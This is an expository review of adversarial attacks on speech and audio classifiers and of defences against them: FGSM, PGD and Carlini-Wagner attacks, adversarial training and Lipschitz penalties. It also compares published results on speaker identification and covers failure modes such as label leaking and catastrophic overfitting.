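# Adversarial training and Lipschitz penalties for robust speech and audio classifiers

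## How audio classifiers are attacked and how robustness is measured

An audio classifier is a program that sorts recordings into a fixed set of classes, which may be people, command words or kinds of sound. Most are now neural networks, which share a weakness that researchers first studied in image classifiers. Someone who can work out how the network responds to its input can make a very small change to that input and get a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In audio, it is usually the original recording plus a faint noise that a listener may not notice.

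Two training methods aim to remove the weakness. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked recordings generated while it learns. A Lipschitz penalty is a term in the training loss that grows when the output changes too much relative to the change in the input. Whether either method works depends on who attacks, how they attack and how much noise they add.

### From waveform to class scores

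A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that track the air pressure at regular intervals. Audio software commonly scales them to lie between −1 and 1. Five seconds of mid-quality sound contains 110,250 samples (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2019, *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*).

Some classifiers read the waveform samples directly, but many first pass them through a log-mel front end, a fixed calculation with no learned parameters. It cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and measures the energy at each frequency in each frame. It then pools the frequencies into bands that are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, and takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. The result is the log-mel spectrogram, a table of time against pitch. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts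 in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) gives the usual reasons for using this table, which are that it is compact and that its bands match the resolution of human hearing.

The network turns the table into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier outputs the most probable class.

Most robustness experiments concern three tasks. The first is speaker identification, in which a classifier chooses the speaker of each recording from a fixed list of people. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 251 audiobook readers. Speaker verification is a related task in which a system uses a threshold to accept or reject a claimed identity. The second task is keyword spotting, which picks a command word out of a short clip.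 The third is environmental sound classification, which covers sounds such as crying babies, engines and car horns.

### Changing the waveform or changing the spectrogram

Training a network uses gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes gradients for the input instead.

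If every step of the front end has a derivative, the calculation reaches all the way back to the sound. Jati and colleagues built their front end in this way. Write x for the waveform, s for the spectrogram, L for the loss and J for the matrix of derivatives of every spectrogram cell with respect to every sample. The chain rule then gives

∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇ₛL

and the attacker knows, for each of the hundred thousand samples, whether raising it would help or hurt the classifier. The attack produces a waveform that anyone can save and submit.

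Earlier attacks on speaker recognition mostly altered the spectrogram or similar features, not the waveform. This is easier, but the altered features must be converted back to sound before they can fool a system that takes recordings. A spectrogram's frames overlap, so neighbouring values depend on the same samples, and an arbitrary change may not correspond to any waveform. A mel spectrogram also discards phase, the alignment of the waves in time. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) measured the reconstruction error on music. Audio rebuilt from ordinary spectrograms with the phase kept was nearly perfect, with an error more than 90 decibels below the signal. With mel spectrograms and estimated phase, the error was less than 20 decibels below the signal, even without an attack.

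Spectrogram attacks are still used because they are convenient in training. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026), on detecting synthetic speech, perturbs the log-mel table directly because this avoids rebuilding a waveform and extracting its features again. The resulting robustness applies to an attacker who can change the features between the front end and the network. Perturbation budgets for the waveform and the spectrogram also do not convert into each other. Because the front end takes logarithms, a noise that is barely noticeable beside a loud vowel can greatly raise the value of a nearly silent band.

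### Threat models

A robustness result means little unless the attacker's assumed goals, knowledge and capabilities are stated. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls these assumptions the threat model and argues that, without one, no experiment could refute the claims made for a defence.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as the name of the account holder the attacker wants to impersonate. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so stopping untargeted attacks is stronger evidence of robustness than stopping targeted ones. Jati and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, as did *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022).

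A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and must either send recordings to the system and observe its outputs, or attack a substitute model and hope that the adversarial examples also fool the target. Evaluations normally assume a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works.

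An attacker can know the model without knowing the defence, so Chen and colleagues classify attackers by both kinds of knowledge. Their four cases range from a black-box attacker who is unaware of any defence to a white-box attacker who knows its every setting. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with full knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with any other attack to be of very limited value, because existing attacks, with their default settings, were tuned on older defences.

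An adaptive evaluation can still miss attacks that break a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have broken them all, and they concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Adapting an attack to adversarial training is comparatively simple because the defence is entirely in the weights, which a white-box attack already takes into account. The attacker only has to choose the loss, step size, number of steps and starting points. A defence that filters or randomises the recording requires more adaptation.

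What the attacker may do is usually a matter of size. The attacked recording is x + η, where η is the added noise, and the perturbation budget ε caps η in some norm:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single sample. A budget of 0.002 lets the attacker move every sample by up to 0.002. On a 16-bit file, which divides each side of zero into 32,768 steps, that is about 65 steps.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it limits the total energy of the noise. The attacker may spread that energy evenly or spend it in one place.

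In a five-second clip of 110,250 samples, changing every sample by 0.002 adds a hiss with an ℓ2 norm of 0.002 × √110,250, or about 0.66. An ℓ2 budget of 0.66 allows this hiss, but it also allows a loud click that changes one sample by 0.66. Protection under the ℓ2 norm therefore may not carry over to the ℓ∞ norm, or vice versa.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why a change as small as 0.002 can be enough. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, an attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn, which is about 220m for the clip above. Random noise of the same loudness mostly cancels out. If all the weights have size m, it typically shifts the output by only εm√n, or about 0.66m. The log-mel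 front end is far from linear, but for small changes the gradient takes the place of the weights, and the comparison still roughly holds. It also explains why training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on attacks.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend their use because a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Two newer attacks are not limited by a norm budget, so training against noise of at most 0.002 per sample gives no assurance against them. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) alters a neural compressor's encoding of the audio and decodes the result. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) changes speech features and uses a vocoder, a network that turns features into sound, to generate a new waveform. Its examples still gave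 a speech recogniser a word error rate of 78% after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again on smartphones.

### FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the loss as a straight slope near the recording. For a small η,

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + Σ ηᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to sample i. If no ηᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The attacked recording is therefore

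x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y, θ))

with y the true class and θ the network's weights. In practice the attacker runs the recording through the classifier once, computes the loss for the true class, carries the gradient back to the waveform, throws away everything except its signs, and adds or subtracts ε at each sample. All this costs one gradient calculation.

The real loss is curved, and a full step of size ε can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks at the slope afresh before each one:

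xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y, θ)) ]

Here xₜ is the recording after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that brings the result back into the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips any sample that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The attack often starts from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from several such points. PGD-k is the attack with k steps. Jati et al. and Chen et al. both set α to ε/5, or 0.0004 when ε is 0.002, so a sample that starts from its original value and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit in five steps. Any further steps let samples change direction as the gradient changes.

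Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD should be the standard test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images, and the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their evidence comes from two datasets of small images. The larger images, from CIFAR-10, have 3,072 values each, and the five-second clip has more than thirty times as many.

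FGSM and PGD ask how much damage a fixed budget allows. The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, asks for the smallest change that succeeds. Let M(x′) be the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so that the classifier is right as long as M is positive. The untargeted form of the attack looks for the η that minimises

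‖η‖₂² + c · max( M(x + η) + κ, 0 )

The first term keeps the noise quiet. The second pushes the true class's score below that of the highest-scoring other class and falls to zero once the gap reaches κ, a confidence margin that the attacker picks. The constant c sets the balance between them. The attack fails if c is too small, and the noise is louder than necessary if c is too large. The attacker therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works, running a full optimisation for every value. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of search with 10,000 steps in each, which is why hardly anyone trains against this attack. They also compared seven versions of the second term and found a threefold difference in the size of the resulting noise, with the usual classification loss doing worst.

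In the audio literature, the name "Carlini-Wagner" covers more than one ℓ∞ attack. The version Jati and colleagues ran still searches for a small perturbation, and its noise was about 30 decibels quieter than that of FGSM and PGD at the same ε. Chen and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner loss inside PGD and let the perturbation use the whole ε budget, so the noise was as loud as PGD's. Accuracies reported under "Carlini ℓ∞" and "CW∞" are therefore not comparable between the two papers.

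### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of L(x + η, y, θ) ]

E stands for the average over recordings and their labels. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked recordings. In each round, the program takes a batch of recordings, attacks them using the network's current weights, computes the loss on the attacked versions and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because the weights change, the program generates new attacks in the next round.

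No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses a specific attack to approximate the solution. FGSM needs one extra gradient calculation per batch and PGD-10 needs ten, each passing through the network and the front end. If the attack misses the worst noise, the network never trains on it, and the formula's guarantee no longer holds. The comparison between FGSM and PGD training on speaker identification tests how much this matters in practice.

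Many experiments mix clean and attacked recordings:

L_mix = (1 − w) · L(x, y, θ) + w · L(x′, y, θ)

At w = 1 only the attacked recordings count, and at w = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary training. Jati and colleagues used w = 0.5, with equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings in each batch. Goodfellow and colleagues had chosen the same value in 2014 as a first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no others.

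### The Lipschitz constant

Adversarial training names a budget and trains against attacks inside it. The other approach concerns how steep the network is as a function. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over all pairs of different inputs:

K = sup over x ≠ x′ of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

If K is 10, a change of size 0.1 cannot move the output by more than 1. Proving a low enough K would give a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a given size can alter the prediction for a given recording. K depends on the norms used to measure the input and output changes. Jati and colleagues measured changes in the waveform with ℓ2 and changes in the log-probabilities with ℓ1, the sum of absolute changes. A change within the clip's budget of 0.002 per sample has an ℓ2 norm of at most about 0.66, so it could move the log-probabilities by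 at most about 0.66K in total. A Lipschitz penalty lowers the ratio of output change to input change at the pairs of inputs used in training, but it does not guarantee a bound for all pairs. A later section explains how Jati and colleagues' method searches for pairs where this ratio is high.

### Gradient masking

Robust accuracy is the share of recordings that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and noise budget. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst possible noise within that budget, since a better attack might find noise that this one missed. The overestimate is worst with gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients no longer point towards adversarial examples that still exist close to the original recordings. A softmax so saturated that the computed gradient rounds to zero is enough to cause this.

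Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on masking. They broke six of these completely and one in part. They judged that PGD adversarial training did not rely on it. They also listed five warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
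- an attack with no limit on the noise still fails on some inputs;
- random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none;
- a larger budget does not bring more success.

Any one of these signs is a reason to suspect masking, but their absence proves little. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) built a counterexample that passes all five tests but appears robust only because of masking. Masking has also continued to occur despite the warnings. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found heavy masking in a new image defence, which two existing tests would have exposed.

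One common precaution is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark because it needs no tuning and automatically checks whether its attacks have converged. It is best treated as a minimum, given what Tramèr and colleagues found about automation. For randomised defences, the attacker averages gradients over many random draws, a method also used in the adaptive attacks on speaker recognition discussed later.

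### How loud the noise is

A budget of 0.002 says nothing about audibility until one compares it with the recording. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) makes the comparison in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the recording / power of the noise)

FGSM changes almost every sample by exactly ε, up or down, so at ε = 0.002 its noise has a root-mean-square level of 0.002. A recording with a level of 0.063 has 31.5 times the level of the noise. Power is proportional to the square of level, so the recording has about 1,000 times the noise's power, and the SNR is 20 · log₁₀(31.5), or about 30 dB. Jati and colleagues report an SNR of about 30 dB for FGSM and PGD, and chose their ε for that reason. The same attack on a quieter recording, with a level of 0.02, gives an SNR of only 20 dB, so a single ε produces a range of SNRs across a collection.

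A very small perturbation can be lost when the audio is saved. Jati and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of about 75 dB for the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack. At a recording level of 0.063, that is noise of about 0.00001, roughly a third of one step in a 16-bit file, so rounding would remove many of the changes. Chen and colleagues guard against this by converting every attacked recording back to 16 bits before testing it.

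SNR counts all noise equally, whether or not the speech covers it. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a standard score from the telephone industry, is meant to account for this. It estimates how loud the original and altered recordings would sound at each pitch and moment, compares the estimates, and gives a score from −0.5 to 4.5, where higher is better. Chen and colleagues report both measures for attacks on one speaker identification system. The ℓ∞ attacks in the table had a budget of 0.002. Kenansville, which alters the recording by signal processing, had no ℓ∞ limit.

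| Attack (Chen and colleagues) | SNR (dB) | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.5 | 2.23 |
| PGD-10 | 32.8 | 2.85 |
| PGD-100 | 31.3 | 2.70 |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2, κ = 0 | 53.0 | 4.24 |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2, κ = 50 | 30.4 | 2.46 |
| Kenansville | 8.7 | 1.87 |

PGD does more harm than FGSM even though its noise is a little quieter, because it changes some samples by less than the limit allows. SNR and PESQ do not always change together. Kenansville's SNR is 20 dB worse than FGSM's, but its PESQ is only 0.36 lower. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) deliberately made the two measures diverge by shaping the noise to be less noticeable to listeners, which typically made SNR worse and PESQ better.

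*SirenAttack* (2019) cites a record-industry rule of thumb that noise is imperceptible at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB or more. That threshold looks too low for speech. *TransferBreaker* (2026) kept the ratio at 27 dB and scored a PESQ of 3.0, but acknowledges that a steady hiss may still be faintly audible between words. Averaging the ratio over a whole recording hides this. If the background in a pause has a level of 0.001, FGSM noise at 0.002 is twice that level.

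Listening tests are a better way to measure whether people notice an attack, but few studies make the effort to run them. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 people judged whether recordings were clean. They judged 82% of the untouched originals to be clean, compared with 36% of the recordings in which the attacker had hidden the noise under louder sounds and 14% of those from the basic attack. These attacks were designed to make speech recognisers output a chosen sentence, so the percentages do not carry over to a classifier at ε = 0.002. There is even less evidence for sounds other than speech. PESQ was made for telephone calls, and its scores have no obvious meaning for a siren or a dog's bark. For music, *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) found no experimental evidence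 that the existing perceptual measures work on adversarial noise.

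## FGSM and PGD adversarial training compared on speaker identification

Adversarial training needs an inner attack, and FGSM takes the least computation of those available. In 2020, Jati and colleagues made the first detailed comparison of FGSM and PGD training for speaker identification, to test whether FGSM is good enough to protect a classifier. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had trained a speaker verification system on FGSM examples, but they altered its features instead of the waveform and attacked the system only with FGSM.

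### The experiment

Jati and colleagues used 100 hours of clean speech by 251 readers from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings. They trained on 90% of each reader's recordings and tested on the other 10%.

The network is small, with 219,000 trainable weights. Eight blocks of one-dimensional convolutions slide learned filters along the time axis of the log-mel spectrogram. The next-to-last layer outputs 32 values, from which the last layer computes one logit per speaker.

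They trained three versions of this network, one without a defence, one with FGSM adversarial training and one with PGD-10 adversarial training. A later section covers a fourth version, which used a Lipschitz penalty called ALR. They trained each of the first three for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, by which time training accuracy was close to 100%. Both kinds of adversarial training used batches that were half clean and half attacked, with ε = 0.002. They stopped at ten PGD steps because they lacked the computing resources for more.

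All test attacks were white-box attacks on the waveform, and the ℓ∞ attacks used the same ε as training. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs.

| Attack on the test recordings | Standard training | FGSM training | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 94% | 82% | 92% |
| FGSM | 25% | 20% | 73% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ | 2% | 9% | 58% |
| PGD-100 | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | 0% | 0% | 9% |

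FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and gave no protection against PGD-100. It also gave no protection against FGSM, the attack used in training. Under FGSM, the trained network scored 5 points below the undefended one, a small gap that may be due to chance. In a separate test in the same paper, an undefended network of the same design scored 98% on clean recordings and 19% under FGSM. It is safer to conclude that FGSM training had no effect on robustness to FGSM than that it reduced it.

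PGD-10 training lowered clean accuracy by only 2 points and raised accuracy under PGD-100 from zero to 43%. However, noise at an SNR of about 30 dB can still make the network misclassify more than half of the recordings it classifies correctly when clean. The undefended network's accuracy fell to zero under much quieter noise, with an SNR of about 40 dB and a PESQ score above 4. PGD-10 training outperformed the other methods across attack ε values from 0.0005 to 0.005, although it used only one ε value in training.

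An attacker may take more steps than the defender did in training. Accuracy under PGD fell from about 48% with 10 steps to 45% with 20 and 43% with 100. Jati and colleagues suggest that 20 to 30 steps may be enough to bring the noise to the edge of the budget, but five steps of ε/5 can already do that. The later losses therefore probably come from samples whose noise changes direction during the attack. Accuracy falls more slowly as steps are added, so more steps of the same kind would probably do little further damage. Attacks with another loss or many random starting points could still lower accuracy, so 43% is an upper bound on this network's worst-case accuracy. Later sections examine the higher accuracies that other groups have since reported for PGD training on speaker identification.

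An attacker without access to the weights can also sharply reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy. PGD-100 examples computed on a different network with 4.4 million weights cut the small network's accuracy from 98% to 8%. Examples computed on the small network cut the other network's accuracy from 87% to 36%.

### Training on random noise

Speaker recognition systems commonly train on noisy recordings, so Jati and colleagues tested whether noise alone would defend against attacks. They added white Gaussian noise, scaled by the attacker's ε, to the training data of the undefended network. Clean accuracy rose from 94% to 95%, but accuracy under FGSM fell from 25% to 17% and accuracy under PGD-100 stayed at zero.

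*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had reported a similar result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The random noise moved every pixel up or down by exactly ε, as FGSM does. At the smallest ε, accuracy under FGSM was 38.8% with random-noise training and 40.7% without it. Both results agree with the linear estimate in the previous section, which predicted that random noise would be a poor substitute for attacks.

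### Robustness under another norm

A network trained with PGD-10 was only 9% accurate under the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack. Jati and colleagues think this is probably because the training used ℓ∞ noise. Robustness may well fail to carry over between norms, but this test cannot establish that because the attack had no limit on how loud its noise could be. The attack searches for the quietest noise that succeeds, so it may still fool a robust network by using louder noise. Telling whether training helped would therefore require the noise level for each training method, but the paper gives only one SNR for this attack, about 75 dB.

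If noise at 75 dB really did fool the PGD-trained network, nearly all of these adversarial examples would lie inside the ℓ∞ budget or just outside it. In five seconds of LibriSpeech audio (80,000 samples) with a level of 0.063, such noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.003, so at most two samples could change by more than 0.002. PGD-100 would have missed these examples, and the network's true robust accuracy would be closer to 9% than to 43%. If the attack instead needed much louder noise to fool the PGD-trained network, then training did help under ℓ2, and the 9% figure does not reflect the benefit. The published numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

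The one other set of results on speech comes from *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks...* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021), which used 40 LibriSpeech speakers and 1,283 test recordings. They took a network already trained to distinguish 6,114 other speakers and trained it further on attacked recordings. Under the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack, the undefended network was 1.4% accurate. PGD training raised this to 4.4% at ε = 0.001 and 32.5% at ε = 0.01, but clean accuracy fell to 70.9% at the larger ε.

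These figures have the same weakness, since the attack again had no fixed budget. The attack also took only ten optimisation steps for each value of the constant c, compared with the 10,000 that Carlini and Wagner used, so it may have failed on some recordings because the search ended early. A fair test of transfer between norms would fix an ℓ2 budget, or compare the size of the noise needed to cause an error with and without adversarial training.

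### Label leaking

One-step adversarial training had failed before on images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites evidence that the robustness it provides comes mainly from gradient masking. One form of this failure produces suspiciously high accuracy.

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples and found that it was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images (86% to 89%, depending on the budget) than on clean ones (76.6%). Because a real attack cannot improve a classifier's accuracy, they concluded that the noise contained information about the correct label, and called this label leaking.

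The leak is possible because FGSM uses the true class to compute its noise. In a linear classifier with a weight vector wₖ and a probability pₖ for each class k, the gradient of the usual classification loss is

∇ₓL = Σₖ pₖwₖ − w_y

where y is the true class. The last term depends only on y, so the noise contains a pattern specific to that class. A linear classifier cannot exploit the pattern, because subtracting w_y lowers the score of the true class. A deep network can learn to recognise the pattern itself and to name the class it belongs to. One step from a clean input makes this easy, because the transformation is simple and nearly the same each time.

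Kurakin and colleagues tested for label leaking by comparing attacks that use the true label with attacks that do not. A label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the example made with the label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. When they trained and tested with a one-step attack towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, accuracy under attack was 72% to 73%, below the clean accuracy of 77.3%. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, whose noise is harder to predict. They therefore advised against using FGSM to measure robustness.

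Label leaking can also go unnoticed. The same team re-examined an FGSM-trained digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues built in 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The attack caused so many errors on other images that the overall accuracy looked normal.

The true label may not be necessary for this effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found higher accuracy on attacked images even when the attack did not use the true label. The paper proposes that curvature causes this. After one-step training, the gradient at the clean image and the gradient a short distance away can point in slightly opposite directions. A full step along the first gradient then passes over a small rise in the loss and ends where the loss is lower than at the start.

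### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, identified a sudden failure in FGSM training. The network becomes moderately robust, then its accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a couple of epochs while it still resists FGSM. They named this catastrophic overfitting because the network overfits to FGSM. Their networks classified CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and they tested with 50 PGD steps from ten random starting points.

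| Training on CIFAR-10 (Wong and colleagues) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unchanged image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step ε | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

They attribute the collapse to the noise the network trains on. Starting from the unchanged image, FGSM moves each pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, or leaves it alone if the gradient is zero. The network never trains on values in between, so it can become robust to only the values it has seen. When they attacked collapsed networks with PGD, the noise did tend to have more intermediate values. A random start adds the missing values, but a step of 2ε pushes every pixel back to +ε or −ε, whatever the start, and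 the collapse returns.

The collapse is hard to notice from the training loss, which measures performance only on one-step examples. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under PGD-10 falls from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch while the network continues to resist the training attack. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse on CIFAR-10 at about the thirteenth epoch. Accuracy under FGSM rose sharply at that point on both training and test images, so someone watching only the FGSM results would conclude that training was going better.

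*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this failure as similar to label leaking. It separates the information a network gets from the image in a one-step example from the information it gets from the noise. At the collapse, the parts of the network that respond to the noise become dominant and suppress the parts that respond to the image. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a similar account, comparing the noise to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that controls a network's output. On both accounts, the network classifies one-step examples by their noise, and it fails against PGD because PGD produces a different kind of noise.

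### Do these failures explain the speaker results?

Label leaking should produce higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean recordings, but Jati and colleagues measured 20% under FGSM and 82% on clean recordings. Catastrophic overfitting should produce high accuracy under FGSM and almost none under PGD. The zero accuracy under PGD-100 fits that pattern, but the 20% under FGSM does not. When these two failures occur in image classifiers, FGSM training still protects the model against FGSM, which it did not do here.

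Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020) got a different result on the same task in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*. They again used 251 LibriSpeech speakers, a network of eight convolutional blocks and ε = 0.002. Their FGSM-trained network scored 97.6% on clean recordings, 57.0% under FGSM and 9.6% under PGD-40. Their undefended network scored only 6.0% under FGSM, so FGSM training clearly helped against that attack, although the protection was still poor.

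Joshi and colleagues found another pattern with their larger, pretrained network. Their multi-step attack was PGD without a random start. The table below compares the three groups' FGSM-trained networks, each tested at its training ε. The last row gives results at ε = 0.01 for a network trained on ε values drawn at random up to 0.01.

| FGSM training on speech | Training ε | Clean | FGSM | Multi-step attack |
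|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues | 0.002 | 82% | 20% | 0% |
| Pal and colleagues | 0.002 | 97.6% | 57.0% | 9.6% |
| Joshi and colleagues | 0.001 | 97.5% | 95.0% | 80.9% |
| Joshi and colleagues | 0.01 | 71.9% | 95.8% | 30.6% |
| Joshi and colleagues | 0 to 0.01 | 89.1% | 89.5% | 24.5% |

At ε = 0.001, FGSM training worked fairly well. PGD training raised the network's score under the multi-step attack from 2.3% to 90.3%, and FGSM training achieved most of that gain. The result under the FGSM attack is less informative because that attack barely harmed the undefended network, which still scored 90.0% at ε = 0.001 and 92.3% at ε = 0.01.

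At ε = 0.01, accuracy was 24 points higher under FGSM than on clean recordings, which looks like label leaking. The network may instead have adapted to noise. Joshi and colleagues describe fine-tuning it on attacked recordings without the clean half that Jati and colleagues kept, so clean speech may have become unfamiliar. The same network scored 93.8% on recordings with a noise pattern that an attacker had prepared in advance on a different network. That noise was not tailored to individual recordings, so it could hardly have revealed each speaker's identity. Some of the gain may come from easier recordings, since PGD-trained networks also improved on them. A one-step attack that does not use the true label would separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

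Their network trained at ε = 0.1 also shows a sign of gradient masking. Under the multi-step attack, its accuracy rose from 22.2% at ε = 0.01 to 42.2% at ε = 0.2. A properly working attack could not be less effective at the larger budget, which allows all the noise that the smaller one does.

None of this explains the 20%. The ten runs may have produced very different networks, since two runs near 100% and eight near zero would give the same average as ten runs near 20%. Results from one-step training can vary that much. Wong and colleagues trained digit classifiers with an older kind of random start and got a mean robust accuracy of 35% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Alternatively, the speaker network may have resisted FGSM on the training recordings but not on new ones. That would be overfitting in the ordinary sense, which can't be detected from the test accuracies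 alone.

The training settings may also matter. Jati and colleagues trained for 30 epochs with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight. Pal and colleagues trained for 200 epochs using gradient descent with momentum and lowered the learning rate twice. Their undefended network also did better on clean speech, at 99.6% versus 94%. No one has changed these settings one at a time, and the cause of the 20% is still unknown.

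### Repairs to one-step training

Later research has treated one-step training as repairable, at least on images. *SORA* (2026) groups the known repairs by how they work. Some add randomness, as Wong and colleagues did, or use a larger random start and leave out the final clipping. Others add a penalty to the loss, adapt the step size during training, or start each attack from noise saved from earlier epochs.

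GradAlign, a penalty from 2020, trains the network to have aligned gradients at neighbouring points. This makes the loss nearly linear within the budget, so one step approximates many steps well. According to *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), the extra computation can make single-step training as slow as multi-step training, which removes the reason for using it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a penalty that takes less computation. It reports that, before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. This is the overshoot that the curvature explanation of label leaking describes. In its experiments, penalising these examples prevented the collapse with negligible extra computation.

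*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows both how far the repairs have come and how fragile they remain. Its method modifies the FGSM step, begins from a random point x₀ and minimises

L(x_adv, y) + 10 · (1/C) · ‖f(x_adv) − f(x₀)‖₂²

where x_adv is the attacked image, f gives the network's outputs and C is the number of classes. The second term punishes large changes in the output between the start and the end of the attack, much as a Lipschitz penalty does, although it does not divide by the distance between the two inputs. On CIFAR-10 the method reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, within half a point of the best one-step methods in the comparison, for 1.42 times the cost of FGSM training. With the ordinary FGSM step in place of the modified one, and everything else unchanged, one of three runs still collapsed.

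Almost none of these repairs have been tried on audio, and random ε is the only one with a known test on speech. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended drawing a new ε for every training example, after finding that networks trained at a fixed value became robust only to that value. Joshi and colleagues drew ε at random between 0 and 0.01 at each training step. Compared with a fixed ε of 0.01, clean accuracy rose from 71.9% to 89.1%, and the gap between clean and FGSM accuracy almost closed. Under the multi-step attack, accuracy rose from 55.5% to 77.0% at ε = 0.001 but fell from 30.6% to 24.5% at ε = 0.01. Random ε thus reduced overfitting to one noise level, but the network remained vulnerable to the multi-step attack at the full budget of 0.01.

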